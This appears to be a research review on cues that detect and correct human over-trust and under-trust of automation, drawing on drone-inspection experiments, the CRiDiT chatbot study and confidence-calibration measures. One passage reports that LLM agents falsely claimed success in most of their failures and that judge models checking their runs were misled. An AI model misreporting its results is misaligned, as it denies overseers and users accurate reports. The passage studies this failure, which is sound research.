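# Trust calibration cues: how systems detect and correct over-trust and under-trust

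## Over-trust, under-trust and the idea of a triggered cue

A trust calibration cue is a signal that an automated system gives a person who appears to be relying on it too much or too little. It may be a written warning, a sound or an icon, and is meant to make the person reconsider whether to leave the task to the system. Research on such cues is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and draws on decades of work on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who trusted automation more or less than its abilities justified.

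Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people fly a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, the operator either let the drone inspect the road automatically or looked at the image and decided in person. The researchers told operators that people inspecting by hand are right about 75% of the time. In clear weather the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time, so relying on it made sense. When a thunderstorm reduced visibility, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. An indicator on the screen showed the drop the whole time, yet operators who received no further prompt mostly kept using the automatic inspection.

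### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or a person) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, describe this as the most common definition in research on trust in AI. Reliance is a behaviour, such as an operator pressing the button for automatic inspection or a pilot leaving the autopilot on.

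To connect trust with reliance, Lee and See borrowed a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so an operator can trust an automatic controller without relying on it, perhaps because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

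People may also have to rely on a system they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Others may hand over work just to reduce their workload. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) raise this possibility in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* as an objection to studies that infer trust from behaviour. In the drone task, for example, the designers expected an automatic inspection to take about 10 seconds and a manual one about 15, and they set a time limit, so an operator who pressed "Auto" in the storm may have trusted the drone or may have been in a hurry.

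Correcting a person's trust does not always change what they do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

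Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing choices, such as how often people switch to the answer an AI recommends. Scharowski and colleagues hold that a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust. But a questionnaire interrupts the task, and a system that must react while someone is flying a drone or driving a car needs a measure it can read continuously. Okamura and Yamada therefore treat the choice between automatic and manual work as the visible sign of trust. Some papers instead use the term "reliance calibration cue", which is more exact for a signal that responds to behaviour.

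### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Lee and See used "calibration" for the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and under-trust, which they called distrust, is trust that falls short of them. There is some reason to distinguish under-trust from distrust. When Scharowski and colleagues asked 1,485 people to rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems on a standard questionnaire, a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale running from one to the other. Distrust of an unreliable system is also justified, whereas under-trust is by definition a mistake.

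Lee and See describe the resulting behaviour with two terms from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have done the job, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers. Later studies of AI advice count individual cases of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

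Trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong on a given day. Suppose that three days in four are clear and that the drone keeps the success rates given above, so that over the year it is right 80% of the time. An operator whose trust stays at 80% every day trusts the drone too little in clear weather and far too much in a storm. This operator lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. They also describe a second property, resolution, which is poor when a large change in capability changes trust only slightly.

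Making people warier in general would therefore be a poor remedy. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggested, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. One surprising result is weak evidence, but it illustrates the difference between a general readiness to trust and over-trust in a particular situation.

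### Confidence in oneself

Whether someone hands a task to automation depends on how their trust in it compares with their confidence in doing the task themselves. The doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) traces this idea to early studies in which people used automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and worked by hand when their self-confidence was higher. For example, if two operators both think that the drone succeeds 70% of the time, one who expects to spot 60% of potholes unaided presses "Auto", while one who expects to spot 85% inspects in person, even though they trust the drone equally.

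Lewandowsky and colleagues, whose work Okamura reviews, found that the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted reliance. They argued that self-confidence matters more with machines than with human partners, because an operator who delegates to a machine remains solely responsible for the result, while two people can share the blame.

People can wrongly decide whether to rely on a system because they misjudge either the system or themselves. An operator who judges the drone accurately but overrates their own eyesight will still reject help they need. Small errors of trust may do no harm. Someone who believes that a drone is right 95% of the time when it is right 90% of the time over-trusts it in the strict sense, but should still use it if they would be right only 75% of the time alone. Okamura and Yamada's detection method therefore counts a case as over-trust or under-trust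 only when the person chooses the worse performer.

### A constant display and a triggered cue

The older remedy for poor calibration is to keep people informed about the system, and several studies support it. Okamura describes work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated information about a decision aid's confidence improved calibration and how well the person and machine performed together. In a driving simulator study with 59 drivers, Helldin and colleagues showed some of them a display of the automated car's uncertainty. Those drivers trusted the car less than the others, took control faster when they needed to, and could attend to other tasks without risking safety. Seppelt found that continuous feedback on adaptive cruise control supported calibrated trust and reliance.

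With a constant display, users must notice changes in the system's reliability themselves and work out how much to rely on it. A triggered cue appears only when the system detects a mismatch between the user's reliance and its own current reliability. In their survey of 96 trust calibration studies, Wischnewski and colleagues call a method adaptive if the system assesses whether the user is currently relying on it too much or too little, and static otherwise. By this definition, a reliability meter that changes with the weather is still static, because it shows the same reading whether or not the operator has already switched to manual inspection.

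Showing people more of a system's workings can also make them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, as in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others that Wischnewski and colleagues mention. The participants may have had too much to take in.

The drone operators carried on despite the indicator, which conflicts with the earlier findings on continuous displays. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the operators noticed the change but did not yet understand what it meant for the drone's performance, and they acknowledge that a longer experiment might have ended differently. They measured behaviour in bad weather over only six checkpoints. Every group had the indicator on screen, including the groups that received cues, so the experiment tested the effect of adding cues to a display and does not support removing the display.

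### Why a mismatch lasts

Experience alone may not correct poor calibration. Okamura and Yamada argue that people recalibrate only when they meet new evidence, and that they meet new evidence only when they change what they do. Okamura calls this a vicious cycle. The argument comes from a 2003 literature review by Adams, Bruyn and Houde for Defence Research and Development Canada.

Under-trust can persist because it keeps the operator from seeing the system improve. In the drone task, the automatic result appeared only if the operator chose automatic inspection. An operator who stopped trusting the drone during the storm and kept inspecting manually would therefore not see that it had recovered when the sky cleared.

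Over-trust is easier to escape, because an operator who keeps pressing "Auto" still sees the drone's verdicts, along with a picture of the road for three seconds. The operator does not learn whether the verdicts are correct. Okamura and Yamada withheld the right answers, since a real inspection system would not have them either. Where errors are obvious, operators can see for themselves that the automation fails. Okamura notes that trust often falls sharply after a failure, then recovers slowly and seldom completely. Over-trust can thus end without a cue, but only after somebody notices at least one failure, and aboard the *Royal Majesty* that failure was the grounding.

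The operators who ignored the indicator behaved as the argument predicts, but they would have done the same if they had not yet worked out what the indicator meant. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an outside prompt gives a person a reason to change course that their own routine did not.

### The loop

Okamura and Yamada built this prompt into a cycle that runs for as long as the person and the system work together. In five steps:

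1. The system estimates its situational reliability, the probability that it will succeed at the task under present conditions. For the drone this depends on the weather.
2. It estimates the person's reliance from what they do, in this case from the button they press.
3. It compares the two, checking whether the person has left the task to the system or kept it when the other would probably do better. This step also needs an estimate of how well the person performs unaided.
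4. If the choice and the estimates conflict, it gives a cue. If they agree, it stays silent.
5. It observes the response. An operator who switches to manual inspection in the storm receives no more cues, while one who carries on may receive another.

In Okamura's version of the design, a separate "trust calibration AI" runs this loop alongside the AI that performs the task. It never takes over the decision, because the person remains responsible for the outcome. Okamura also wanted the cue to reach the user through a different channel from the ordinary status display, reasoning that someone with badly calibrated trust is probably already having trouble understanding that display.

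The loop infers trust from behaviour, so an operator who delegates to save time gets the same warning as one who has misjudged the drone. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that repeating the cycle does not guarantee that a person's choices will settle on the better option.

The two researchers first discussed the idea in a 2018 conference paper about cars that drive themselves under a person's supervision. Drivers aren't prompted at every junction to choose who should drive, so the 2020 article suggests other evidence of reliance, such as a touch sensor that registers whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. The 2018 paper did not clearly distinguish a person's actual ability from their opinion of it, but the later framework does. If a system relied on the self-assessment of a driver who overrates their own skill, it would treat switching off the automation as a sound choice, whereas a separate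 estimate of the driver's actual ability lets it recognise the same act as under-trust.

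## Detecting that a user relies too much or too little

Before a system can give a cue, it needs a definition of over-trust and under-trust that a program can apply. In the simplest definition, a user over-trusts the system when P_trust, their estimate of its situational reliability, is higher than P_auto, its actual situational reliability, and under-trusts it when P_trust is lower. No sensor measures P_trust directly, and Okamura and Yamada note that signals that could track changes in trust, such as gaze, heart rate and brain activity, usually require special hardware to measure.

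### A rule built on choices

Okamura and Yamada replaced the plain definition with one that uses the user's choice between automatic and manual work. It brings in P_man, the probability that the user succeeds at the task unaided:

- Over-trust: the user chooses the automation while P_man is greater than P_auto.
- Under-trust: the user chooses manual work while P_auto is greater than P_man.

The user's choice between "Auto" and "Manual" serves as a proxy for trust, which the system doesn't measure directly. Since delegation depends on how trust compares with self-confidence, the two researchers treat pressing "Auto" as a sign that the user rates the drone above their own ability, and pressing "Manual" as a sign of the reverse. The system then only has to estimate whether the drone or the user would actually do better.

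Suppose an operator spots potholes correctly 80% of the time (P_man = 0.8), and a storm has cut the drone's accuracy to 50% (P_auto = 0.5). Pressing "Auto" then counts as over-trust and lowers the chance of a correct inspection by 0.3. When the sky clears and P_auto returns to 0.9, pressing "Manual" counts as under-trust.

An operator's choice between automatic and manual control shows which they think is more accurate, but not how accurate they think each one is. Suppose three operators press "Auto" in this storm, where the drone is right 50% of the time and each of them would do better by hand. The first believes the drone is right 70% of the time and that they would be right 60% of the time. The second estimates 50% for the drone and 40% for themselves, and the third estimates 30% and 20%. The rule counts all three as over-trusting, but by the plain definition only the first trusts the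 drone too much, and the third trusts it too little. The second and third have mainly underrated themselves. A cue that questions the choice suits all three, but a message criticising the drone would make the third operator's estimate of it even less accurate.

The rule also misses mistaken beliefs that happen to produce the right choice, such as when an operator flying a drone in clear weather believes it never fails. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) raises a related problem about the whole field. In automation research, trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Yet researchers mostly measure calibrated trust the same way as appropriate reliance, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions, which doesn't show why they followed them.

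Comparing abilities requires estimates of both the automation's probability of success (P_auto) and the user's (P_man). Estimating P_auto is a large problem in its own right. For P_man, Okamura and Yamada suggest using the features of the task and the conditions, or collecting data while users practise. In their experiment, they assumed that every participant would be more accurate than the drone in the storm and less accurate in clear weather. This held on average. Participants who inspected by hand were right about 81% of the time in clear weather, compared with 90% for the drone, and about 86% of the time in the storm, compared with 50% for the drone.

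A particular person's accuracy can differ a lot from the average. Before a second experiment, reported in his dissertation, Okamura measured people's unaided accuracy on the images he planned to use. In clear weather they were right 83% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, while the drone's accuracy was set at 88%. Some of that spread must be luck, but it is three times the drone's five-point advantage, on which the under-trust rule depended. Some operators were probably more accurate than the drone in clear weather, and the system would have cued them for correctly relying on themselves. The over-trust rule had more room for error, because in the storm people averaged 79% and the drone 50%.

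### Two wrong choices in three

A single press of the wrong button may be a slip, or a deliberate check on what the automation will do. Okamura and Yamada's program therefore keeps a list with one entry per checkpoint, marking those where the operator chose "Auto" although P_man exceeded P_auto. It gives a cue when the current choice is wrong and at least one of the two before it was wrong too. An operator who flies into the storm after the sixth checkpoint might produce the following record:

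| Checkpoint | Weather | Choice | Counts as over-trust | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Clear | Auto | No | No |
| 7 | Storm | Auto | Yes | No, since 5 and 6 were sound |
| 8 | Storm | Auto | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Storm | Manual | No | No |
| 10 | Storm | Auto | Yes | Yes, since 8 was wrong |
| 11 | Storm | Manual | No | No |
| 12 | Storm | Manual | No | No |
| 13 | Storm | Auto | Yes | No, since 11 and 12 were sound |

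The cue appears just after the operator presses the button, so in practice it can influence only the next choice. With the probabilities above, an operator who keeps pressing "Auto" loses an expected 0.3 correct inspections at each of checkpoints 7 and 8 before a cue can have any effect.

In return, the window filters out occasional lapses. Suppose an operator has understood the storm but still presses "Auto" by mistake one time in five. A system that reacted to every wrong choice would cue this person at 20% of checkpoints. The window reduces this to about 7%, because it requires another lapse within the previous two checkpoints. It also misses some steady misuse, since an operator who uses the drone at every third checkpoint throughout the storm never receives a cue.

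The 2020 article is inconsistent about when cues could begin. The printed algorithm allows a cue at the eighth checkpoint. According to the text, no cues appeared from the seventh to the ninth checkpoint, but the results include cue rates for the ninth.

For the second experiment, in which the weather both improved and worsened, Okamura added a separate list for under-trust. Wrong choices of "Manual" count only towards an under-trust cue and wrong choices of "Auto" only towards an over-trust cue, so an operator who makes one of each in quick succession gets no cue.

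Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, object that a rule that only counts wrong assignments ignores which tasks the user saw the AI fail at and which cues the user has already received. A failure on one task is more likely to change someone's reliance on similar tasks than on different ones. Fukuchi and Yamada instead trained a model to predict reliance from the user's history of observed failures and cues.

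### When control is continuous

Choices are easy to count when people make them at checkpoints, but a driver or pilot can take control at any moment. Okamura changed the measurement for a third experiment, in which people steered a semi-autonomous drone along a course. Every 0.12 seconds, the program recorded whether the autopilot or the person was flying, and it averaged the last 100 readings, which covered 12 seconds. The person counted as relying on the autopilot if it had flown for more than half of that time, and as flying by hand otherwise.

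This version of the algorithm does not require two wrong choices in three. If the autopilot has been flying, the condition for over-trust is met at the first reading after the storm begins. Someone who takes the controls at once still counts as relying on the autopilot for about six seconds, until their own flying makes up half the window. A longer window would smooth out more brief interventions but lengthen this delay.

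Brief interventions caused another problem. In a questionnaire after the flight, 40% of participants said they had taken over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. In good weather, the rule treats sustained manual flying as under-trust because the autopilot's success rate was above 0.9 and people flying by hand averaged about 0.8. But those rates are for whole stretches of the course, and the estimate used for P_auto did not cover the particular moment when a person saw the drone drifting. Okamura interpreted the takeovers as a strong tendency to under-trust, which may be true of the group but not of every takeover.

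Eye-tracking could separate cases that look the same in a record of control use, such as a pilot who leaves the autopilot on and watches it closely and one who leaves it on and looks away. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a study that combined eye-tracking with how often people relied on the system and compared the result with the system's capability.

### Reasons to delegate that have nothing to do with accuracy

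To allow for operators who delegate because they are in a hurry, Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, that represents the person's willingness to do the task by hand. If the operator in the storm has other work to finish and γ is 0.6, P_man becomes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is just below the drone's 0.5, so pressing "Auto" is no longer over-trust. Any γ below 0.625 has this effect here. A γ above 1 represents someone who prefers to do the task themselves.

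Setting γ to 0.6 also means that an operator who keeps inspecting by hand now counts as under-trusting the drone, even though inspecting by hand is still more accurate. This classification makes sense only if the value of γ is correct for that operator on that day. Okamura and Yamada propose finding γ through experiments that vary the factors behind the choice, including experiments in which people do two tasks at once, but they did not measure it.

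Adjusting cues by γ is also a problem in principle, because the cues then depend on what the user wants. The more a driver wants to answer messages, the fewer over-trust cues the car will give. That may be acceptable in a survey of potholes, but on a road other people bear part of the risk the driver chooses to accept.

In his dissertation, Okamura put the same idea in more general terms, using expected utility. Each outcome gets a value, and the expected utility of a choice is the sum of those values weighted by their probabilities. For automatic work this is

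EU(auto) = P_auto × value of success + (1 − P_auto) × value of failure

and manual work has the same formula with P_man and its own values. Over-trust then means choosing the automation when manual work has the higher expected utility, and under-trust means the opposite. If every success is worth 1 and every failure 0, the original rule returns. Setting the value of a manual success to γ gives the version with the coefficient.

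The formula can also account for the harm a failure does. Suppose the drone is right 90% of the time and the operator 85%, but nobody checks the drone's verdicts, so its errors do more harm. If a correct verdict is worth 1, a drone error −1 and a manual error 0, automatic inspection has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and manual inspection 0.85. Relying on the drone would then count as over-trust, even though it is more accurate.

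In Okamura's driving examples, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. A driver who enjoys driving assigns a higher value to manual outcomes. Where traffic rules forbid automated driving, the automated outcomes have no value, so staying in automatic mode is a mistake however well the car drives. For a driver who wants to send messages, Okamura adds a third option, in which the car drives while the driver types. This option has four outcomes because each task can succeed or fail.

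The system would need a value for every outcome. Okamura describes the extension as a concept that needs further research and testing, and his three experiments used the simple inequalities.

He also limits the method to tasks that the person and the automation can do interchangeably, where the choice between them recurs and performance is the main consideration. Security screening qualifies, as does medical diagnosis when a doctor shares the task with the automation. A patient consulting an AI doctor does not qualify, because the patient can accept or reject a diagnosis but cannot make one, which leaves no P_man to compare. Many people who ask a chatbot questions are likewise unable to produce the answer themselves.

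### A gap between two scores

A detector does not need P_man if it estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness separately and subtracts one from the other. In *CRiDiT* (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust), Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that works this way. It runs on a commercial language model and helps with hiring, corporate finance and legal tasks.

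The machine score estimates, from 0 to 1, how far the system deserves trust. The program divides a total weight of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "uncertain", and the score is the "trustworthy" weight plus half the "uncertain" weight. Each session began with weights of 0.85, 0 and 0.15, for a score of 0.925. Ding and colleagues chose this starting score because the underlying model had scored 0.925 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

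Events during the session revise the score. A flaw in an answer puts most of its weight on "untrustworthy", a correction puts most of its weight on "trustworthy", and a severity rating scales the event's effect. The program combines each event with the earlier evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of pooling evidence that can leave some weight uncommitted. The standard method discards weight that falls on contradictory conclusions, so a run of good results can mask a serious failure. CRiDiT instead uses a variant called PCR5, which returns that weight to the two sides in proportion to what each contributed. By a hand calculation from the published weights, one flaw of maximum severity at the start of a session lowers the score from 0.925 to about 0.73.

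The human score, also from 0 to 1, estimates the user's trust. Its starting value comes from averaging the user's answers to a questionnaire with a seven-point scale. The user then accepts or rejects each chatbot response and rates its reliability and predictability, their own confidence, and how critical the task is.

The program treats acceptances and rejections as evidence. To calculate belief in the system, it divides the number of acceptances by a total equal to the number of decisions plus two. Uncertainty is two divided by the same total, so it shrinks as decisions accumulate. After three acceptances and one rejection, belief is 3/6 and uncertainty is 2/6. If the program adds half the uncertainty to belief, the behavioural score is 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67. The program then calculates a second estimate from the ratings and merges the two, giving behaviour about 85% of the weight.

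The gap is the human score minus the machine score. A gap above a set threshold counts as over-trust, a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust, and anything in between counts as well calibrated. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring. Ding and colleagues set the legal threshold lowest so that the system would react soonest where they judged the risk highest.

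CRiDiT then displays a fixed message. For over-trust, the message begins "Please verify the output carefully." For under-trust, it reassures users that the system generally performs well. CRiDiT also calls for an extra instruction telling the language model to explain its uncertainty and limits when users over-trust it, and to correct a flaw or explain more when they under-trust it.

### Fifteen sessions with CRiDiT

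Ding and colleagues tried the system with 15 people, five for each kind of task, and logged 144 steps. People simulated part of what the finished system would do. Without the participants' knowledge, an observer planted flaws in some of the chatbot's answers, judged how serious each event was, and decided when to send a corrective or explanatory instruction. The machine score therefore reflects the observer's judgements. The researchers did not assign the interventions at random, and 8 of the 21 interventions came within two steps after the user's trust score fell, so one cannot tell from the logs what an intervention caused. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the design, and it does not show how users in general behave.

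All 15 sessions were flagged for under-trust at the start, before the chatbot had answered anything. The machine score began at 0.925, while the human scores began between 0.54 and 0.75, even though participants were fairly willing to trust the chatbot, with an average stated intention of about 5 out of 7. To avoid the flag even under the widest threshold, a participant would have needed to average about 6.1 out of 7 on the opening questionnaire. The high starting machine score also kept over-trust from being flagged early in hiring sessions. The human score cannot exceed 1, so it could be at most 0.075 above the machine score until some event lowered the machine score, and the threshold was 0.08.

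A general knowledge test does not measure how well a model analyses a particular employment dispute. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting score should come from evidence about similar tasks, or that the system should make no judgement until it has enough evidence. The program also failed to reverse the scoring of the opening questionnaire's questions about privacy worries and risk aversion, so more worried participants began with higher trust scores.

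The gap was outside the permitted band on 103 of the 144 steps, 55 of them as over-trust and 48 as under-trust. Showing a cue on all of these steps would mean showing one 72% of the time, which is close to a constant display. Legal sessions had the strictest threshold but crossed it least often, on 64% of steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for finance, because the gaps in legal sessions were smaller. Even a threshold of 0.15 would have left about half of all steps outside the band, so halving the number of flagged steps would have required a still higher threshold.

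Users' trust scores mostly did not respond to the planted flaws. The scores did not change after 16 of 25 degradations, and they rose slightly on average among people without a finance background who did the finance tasks. Participants may have overlooked the flaws, or noticed them and not minded. The score may also measure trust poorly. Under the published formula, each new acceptance or rejection should change it slightly, so an unchanged score may mean that the user entered no new decision.

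The fixed over-trust warning had no visible effect on the trust score. When the system displayed only this warning, the score changed on 5 of 26 over-trust steps. On steps that counted as well calibrated, where CRiDiT shows no warning, it changed on 10 of 29, though the comparison is rough.

Corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust score and the machine score on all six over-trust steps where the observer used them. They did this by raising the machine score, because the observer counts a corrected answer as good evidence about the system. The user's trust score rose on three of the six steps. Explanations that added information without changing the answer narrowed the gap on only one of four over-trust steps, because they left the machine score unchanged and usually raised the user's trust. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend corrections for over-trust.

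A corrected answer deserves more trust, and fixing an error may serve the user better than warning about it. A narrower gap after a correction therefore does not mean that anyone became more careful. Someone must also find the error before it can be corrected, and in these sessions the observer had often planted it. The user's trust fell after three of the nine corrections, possibly because the correction exposed a flaw the user had missed.

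### What each design can mistake for miscalibration

One legal session shows that the gap between the human and machine scores can change even when the human score stays the same. The participant, who had no legal background, began with a human score of 0.658 and a gap of −0.267. At the third step, the observer planted a flaw that lowered the machine score to 0.730 and changed the gap to −0.072. The participant looked almost well calibrated because the chatbot had become worse. By the fifth step, the human score had risen to 0.876 and another flaw had lowered the machine score to 0.492. The gap was then +0.384, the largest over-trust in the session.

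That reading came from the order of the updates. CRiDiT lowers the machine score when the observer marks the flaw, before the user sees the answer, but revises the human score only after the user has rated the answer. The log therefore showed over-trust in an answer the participant had not yet seen. At the next step the participant's score fell to 0.650. The inequality rule avoids this mistake because the weather and the reliability indicator change before the operator has to choose.

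Haste can mislead CRiDiT as well as the inequality rule, because each acceptance raises the human score, whatever the reason. Only the inequality rule has a proposed correction, the coefficient γ, which is untested.

CRiDiT can flag people who are making good decisions. For example, a user who accepts sound answers but rates them cautiously may fall below the machine score and count as under-trusting. The inequality rule flags a choice only when it calculates that the choice is the worse one, so its false alarms come from bad estimates of the two success probabilities, as with the operator who is better than the drone in clear weather.

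CRiDiT's calculation leaves out the user's own ability. If a person's trust score is 0.8 and the machine score is 0.7, CRiDiT reports over-trust, even if the person would be right only half the time without help and should keep using the system. The user's mistakes can also lower the machine score. Ding and colleagues found that participants sometimes wrote malformed prompts, and the poor answers that followed counted against the chatbot.

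One advantage of the inequality rule is that P_auto and P_man are both probabilities of succeeding at the same task, so a difference of 0.3 means three more correct inspections in ten. The scale of CRiDiT's scores isn't defined by anything outside the program, so a gap of 0.07 has no comparable meaning. Ding and colleagues attribute part of the problem to this arbitrary scale and to the loss of information about the evidence behind a score when it is reduced to a single number. When a gap appears, the system cannot determine whether to correct the answer or address the user.

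Their proposed remedy would make the chatbot study more like the drone experiments. If participants chose among options of independently known quality, picking the weaker one would be clear evidence of a mistake by the participant. Their own study could not include this comparison. To control when flaws occurred, they had used tasks simple enough for the chatbot to do adequately unless the observer intervened, which removed the natural variation in quality that the comparison needs.

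## Why the cue depends on the system predicting its own errors

The inequality rule and CRiDiT both need an estimate of the system's reliability. In the experiments so far, people supplied it by fixing the drone's accuracy in advance or marking the chatbot's flaws by hand. In ordinary use, the system has to estimate its own reliability, and the estimate can be wrong.

Suppose dirt on the lens cuts the drone's accuracy to 50% on a clear day, while the program's estimate stays at 90%. Two operators would each be right 80% of the time by hand. One keeps pressing "Auto" and receives no cue, because the program still estimates that the drone is more accurate. The other notices odd results and switches to manual inspection. After two such choices, the program gives this operator an under-trust cue, which recommends the drone even though manual inspection is now more accurate.

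Language model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, often fail without warning. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents worked on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose database shows whether the agent succeeded. Among agent designs that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. A warning triggered by the agent's own report would not have appeared in any of those cases. False claims of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents said they were finished after little exploration.

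The standard safeguard is a second language model that reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent succeeded. On AppWorld, agents sometimes claimed to have finished after only reading data, and the judges took long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. Confidence calibration is the match between these scores and how often the system is right, so that of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

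ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

Because calibration describes groups of answers, a cue about one particular output needs error prediction, the ability to tell case by case which outputs are likely to be wrong. Researchers call this discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity, and they usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

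*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its answers have the same score. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. By the formula above, its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, far worse than Model A's, but its AUROC is 1. A user could find all of Model B's errors by looking for answers with 60% confidence.

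Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Developers can often correct it after training by rescaling the scores, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changing the model's architecture or training (Li and Steyvers, 2025, *Beyond Accuracy*). Relabelling Model B's 95% scores as 100% and its 60% scores as 0% would bring its ECE to zero. Model A gives every answer the same score, so no relabelling can separate its errors from its correct answers.

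The drone's weather-based estimate falls between these two models. If three days in four are clear, and the drone is 90% accurate in clear weather and 50% accurate in storms, the estimate is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is about 0.73. But during a storm every image gets the same 50% score, so the AUROC is 0.5. An operator can use the estimate to decide to take over during a storm, but not to identify which of the drone's judgments in the storm are wrong.

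### When a flag helps

The simplest cue about a single output is a flag, a mark telling the user that the output is probably wrong. Suppose an error predictor flags 60% of a system's errors and also, by mistake, 10% of its correct outputs. The user does every flagged item again and succeeds on 70% of them. For 100 outputs, the result depends on how accurate the system was to begin with:

| | System right 80% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
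|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 12 of 20 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 8 of 80 | 9.5 of 95 |
| Flags in total | 20 | 12.5 |
| Flagged items correct if the user leaves them | 8 (40%) | 9.5 (76%) |
| Flagged items correct if the user redoes them | 14 | 8.75 |
| All items correct after redoing | 86 | 94.25 |

Redoing the flagged items gains six correct answers when the system is 80% accurate and loses three-quarters of an answer when it is 95% accurate. The error predictor has an AUROC of 0.75 in both cases, but the more accurate system makes so few errors that most flags fall on correct outputs.

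More generally, suppose the system flags F items and has a success rate of s on them. If the user leaves these items alone, F × s of them are correct, and if the user redoes them, F × P_man are correct. Redoing them therefore changes the number of correct items by F × (P_man − s), so a flag helps only if P_man is greater than s. This is the earlier rule for over-trust, with P_auto measured only on the flagged items.

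The condition can also be written in terms of the predictor. If the system's accuracy is a, the predictor flags a share h of the errors and a share f of the correct outputs, then s = a×f ÷ (a×f + (1 − a)×h), and the condition becomes

h ÷ f > [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [(1 − P_man) ÷ P_man]

For flags to help a user who succeeds 70% of the time, h ÷ f must be at least 1.7 when the system is 80% accurate and 8.1 when it is 95% accurate. In the example the ratio is 6, so the flags stop helping this user once the system's accuracy passes 93.3%. At 99% accuracy the ratio would have to exceed 42, so a predictor that still caught 60% of errors could flag no more than about 1.4% of correct outputs.

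For an accurate system, a predictor that catches fewer errors can be more useful. If the designer of the 95% system raises the threshold so that the predictor flags only 30% of errors and 2% of correct outputs, it raises 3.4 flags per 100 outputs. The system is right on 56% of the flagged outputs, and the user who redoes them gains about half a correct answer per 100 outputs.

P_man is the user's success rate on the flagged items, which may be lower than their overall rate because, for example, blurred images are hard for both drones and people. If the 70% user gets only 35% of flagged items right, redoing them loses a correct answer even when the system is only 80% accurate. However, a user who checks a flagged output and can recognise a correct one can keep it, and may do better than both options in the table. Checking and redoing also take time, which the condition leaves out.

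Li and Steyvers extend the idea from flags to graded scores. They define a switch point, the confidence level at which the AI is as accurate as the person. The best policy is to use the AI's answer above that point and one's own below it. Their formula for the pair's accuracy depends on the person's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the AI's discrimination. For example, calculating from the formula for a person who is right 70% of the time, an AI with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.6 brings the pair to about 80%, hardly better than the AI alone. An AI with 75% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.9 brings the pair to about 85%.

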